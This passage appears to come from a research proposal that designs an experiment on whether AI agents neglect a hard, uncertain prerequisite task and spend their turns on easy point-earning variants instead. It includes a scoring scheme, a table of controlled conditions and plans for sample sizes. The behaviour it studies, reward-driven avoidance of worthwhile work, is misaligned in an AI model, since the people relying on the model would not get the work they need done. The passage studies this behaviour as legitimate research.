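The instructions would explain these rewards and what the prerequisite unlocks. An agent that skips it earns 20 + 40 × 0.1 = 24 points. An agent that keeps trying needs five attempts on average and then has enough turns for all 40 ordinary tasks, which gives it about 41 points. Doing the first 20 tasks before the prerequisite doesn't lower the score, so that order alone wouldn't count as neglect. The important measure is how many turns the agent spends on trivial variants while the prerequisite is still unsolved.

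Researchers could then change one condition at a time:

| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habits from training data | Reword the prerequisite as a familiar exercise with the same success rate | The agent attempts it more often |
| Missing memory | Show a complete log of attempts and open tasks before each choice | The agent returns to it after failures |
| Budget limits | Compare 20 turns with 60 | The agent skips it with 20 turns but not with 60 |
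| Avoidance of difficulty | Make an attempt take five turns but always succeed | The agent completes this version but neglects the original |

With 20 turns, the first 20 ordinary tasks fill the budget and each attempt at the prerequisite means giving up about a point, so an agent that skips the prerequisite only under this budget is using its turns sensibly. The last change removes the failures, but the prerequisite still takes five turns on average. The instructions should state the success rate in both versions, because an agent that doesn't know it might reasonably conclude after a few failures that the task is impossible. If the agent still pursues only the certain version, neither the average number of turns nor a wrong estimate of its chances can explain the difference.

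About 40 sessions per condition would be enough to distinguish an agent that completes the prerequisite in half of its sessions from one that does so in 80%. Researchers could also train the model on the points it earns and repeat the test at intervals. If the model attempted the prerequisite less often as training continued, while the prerequisite remained worth pursuing, the model would have abandoned it in the same sense as the Atari agents did.
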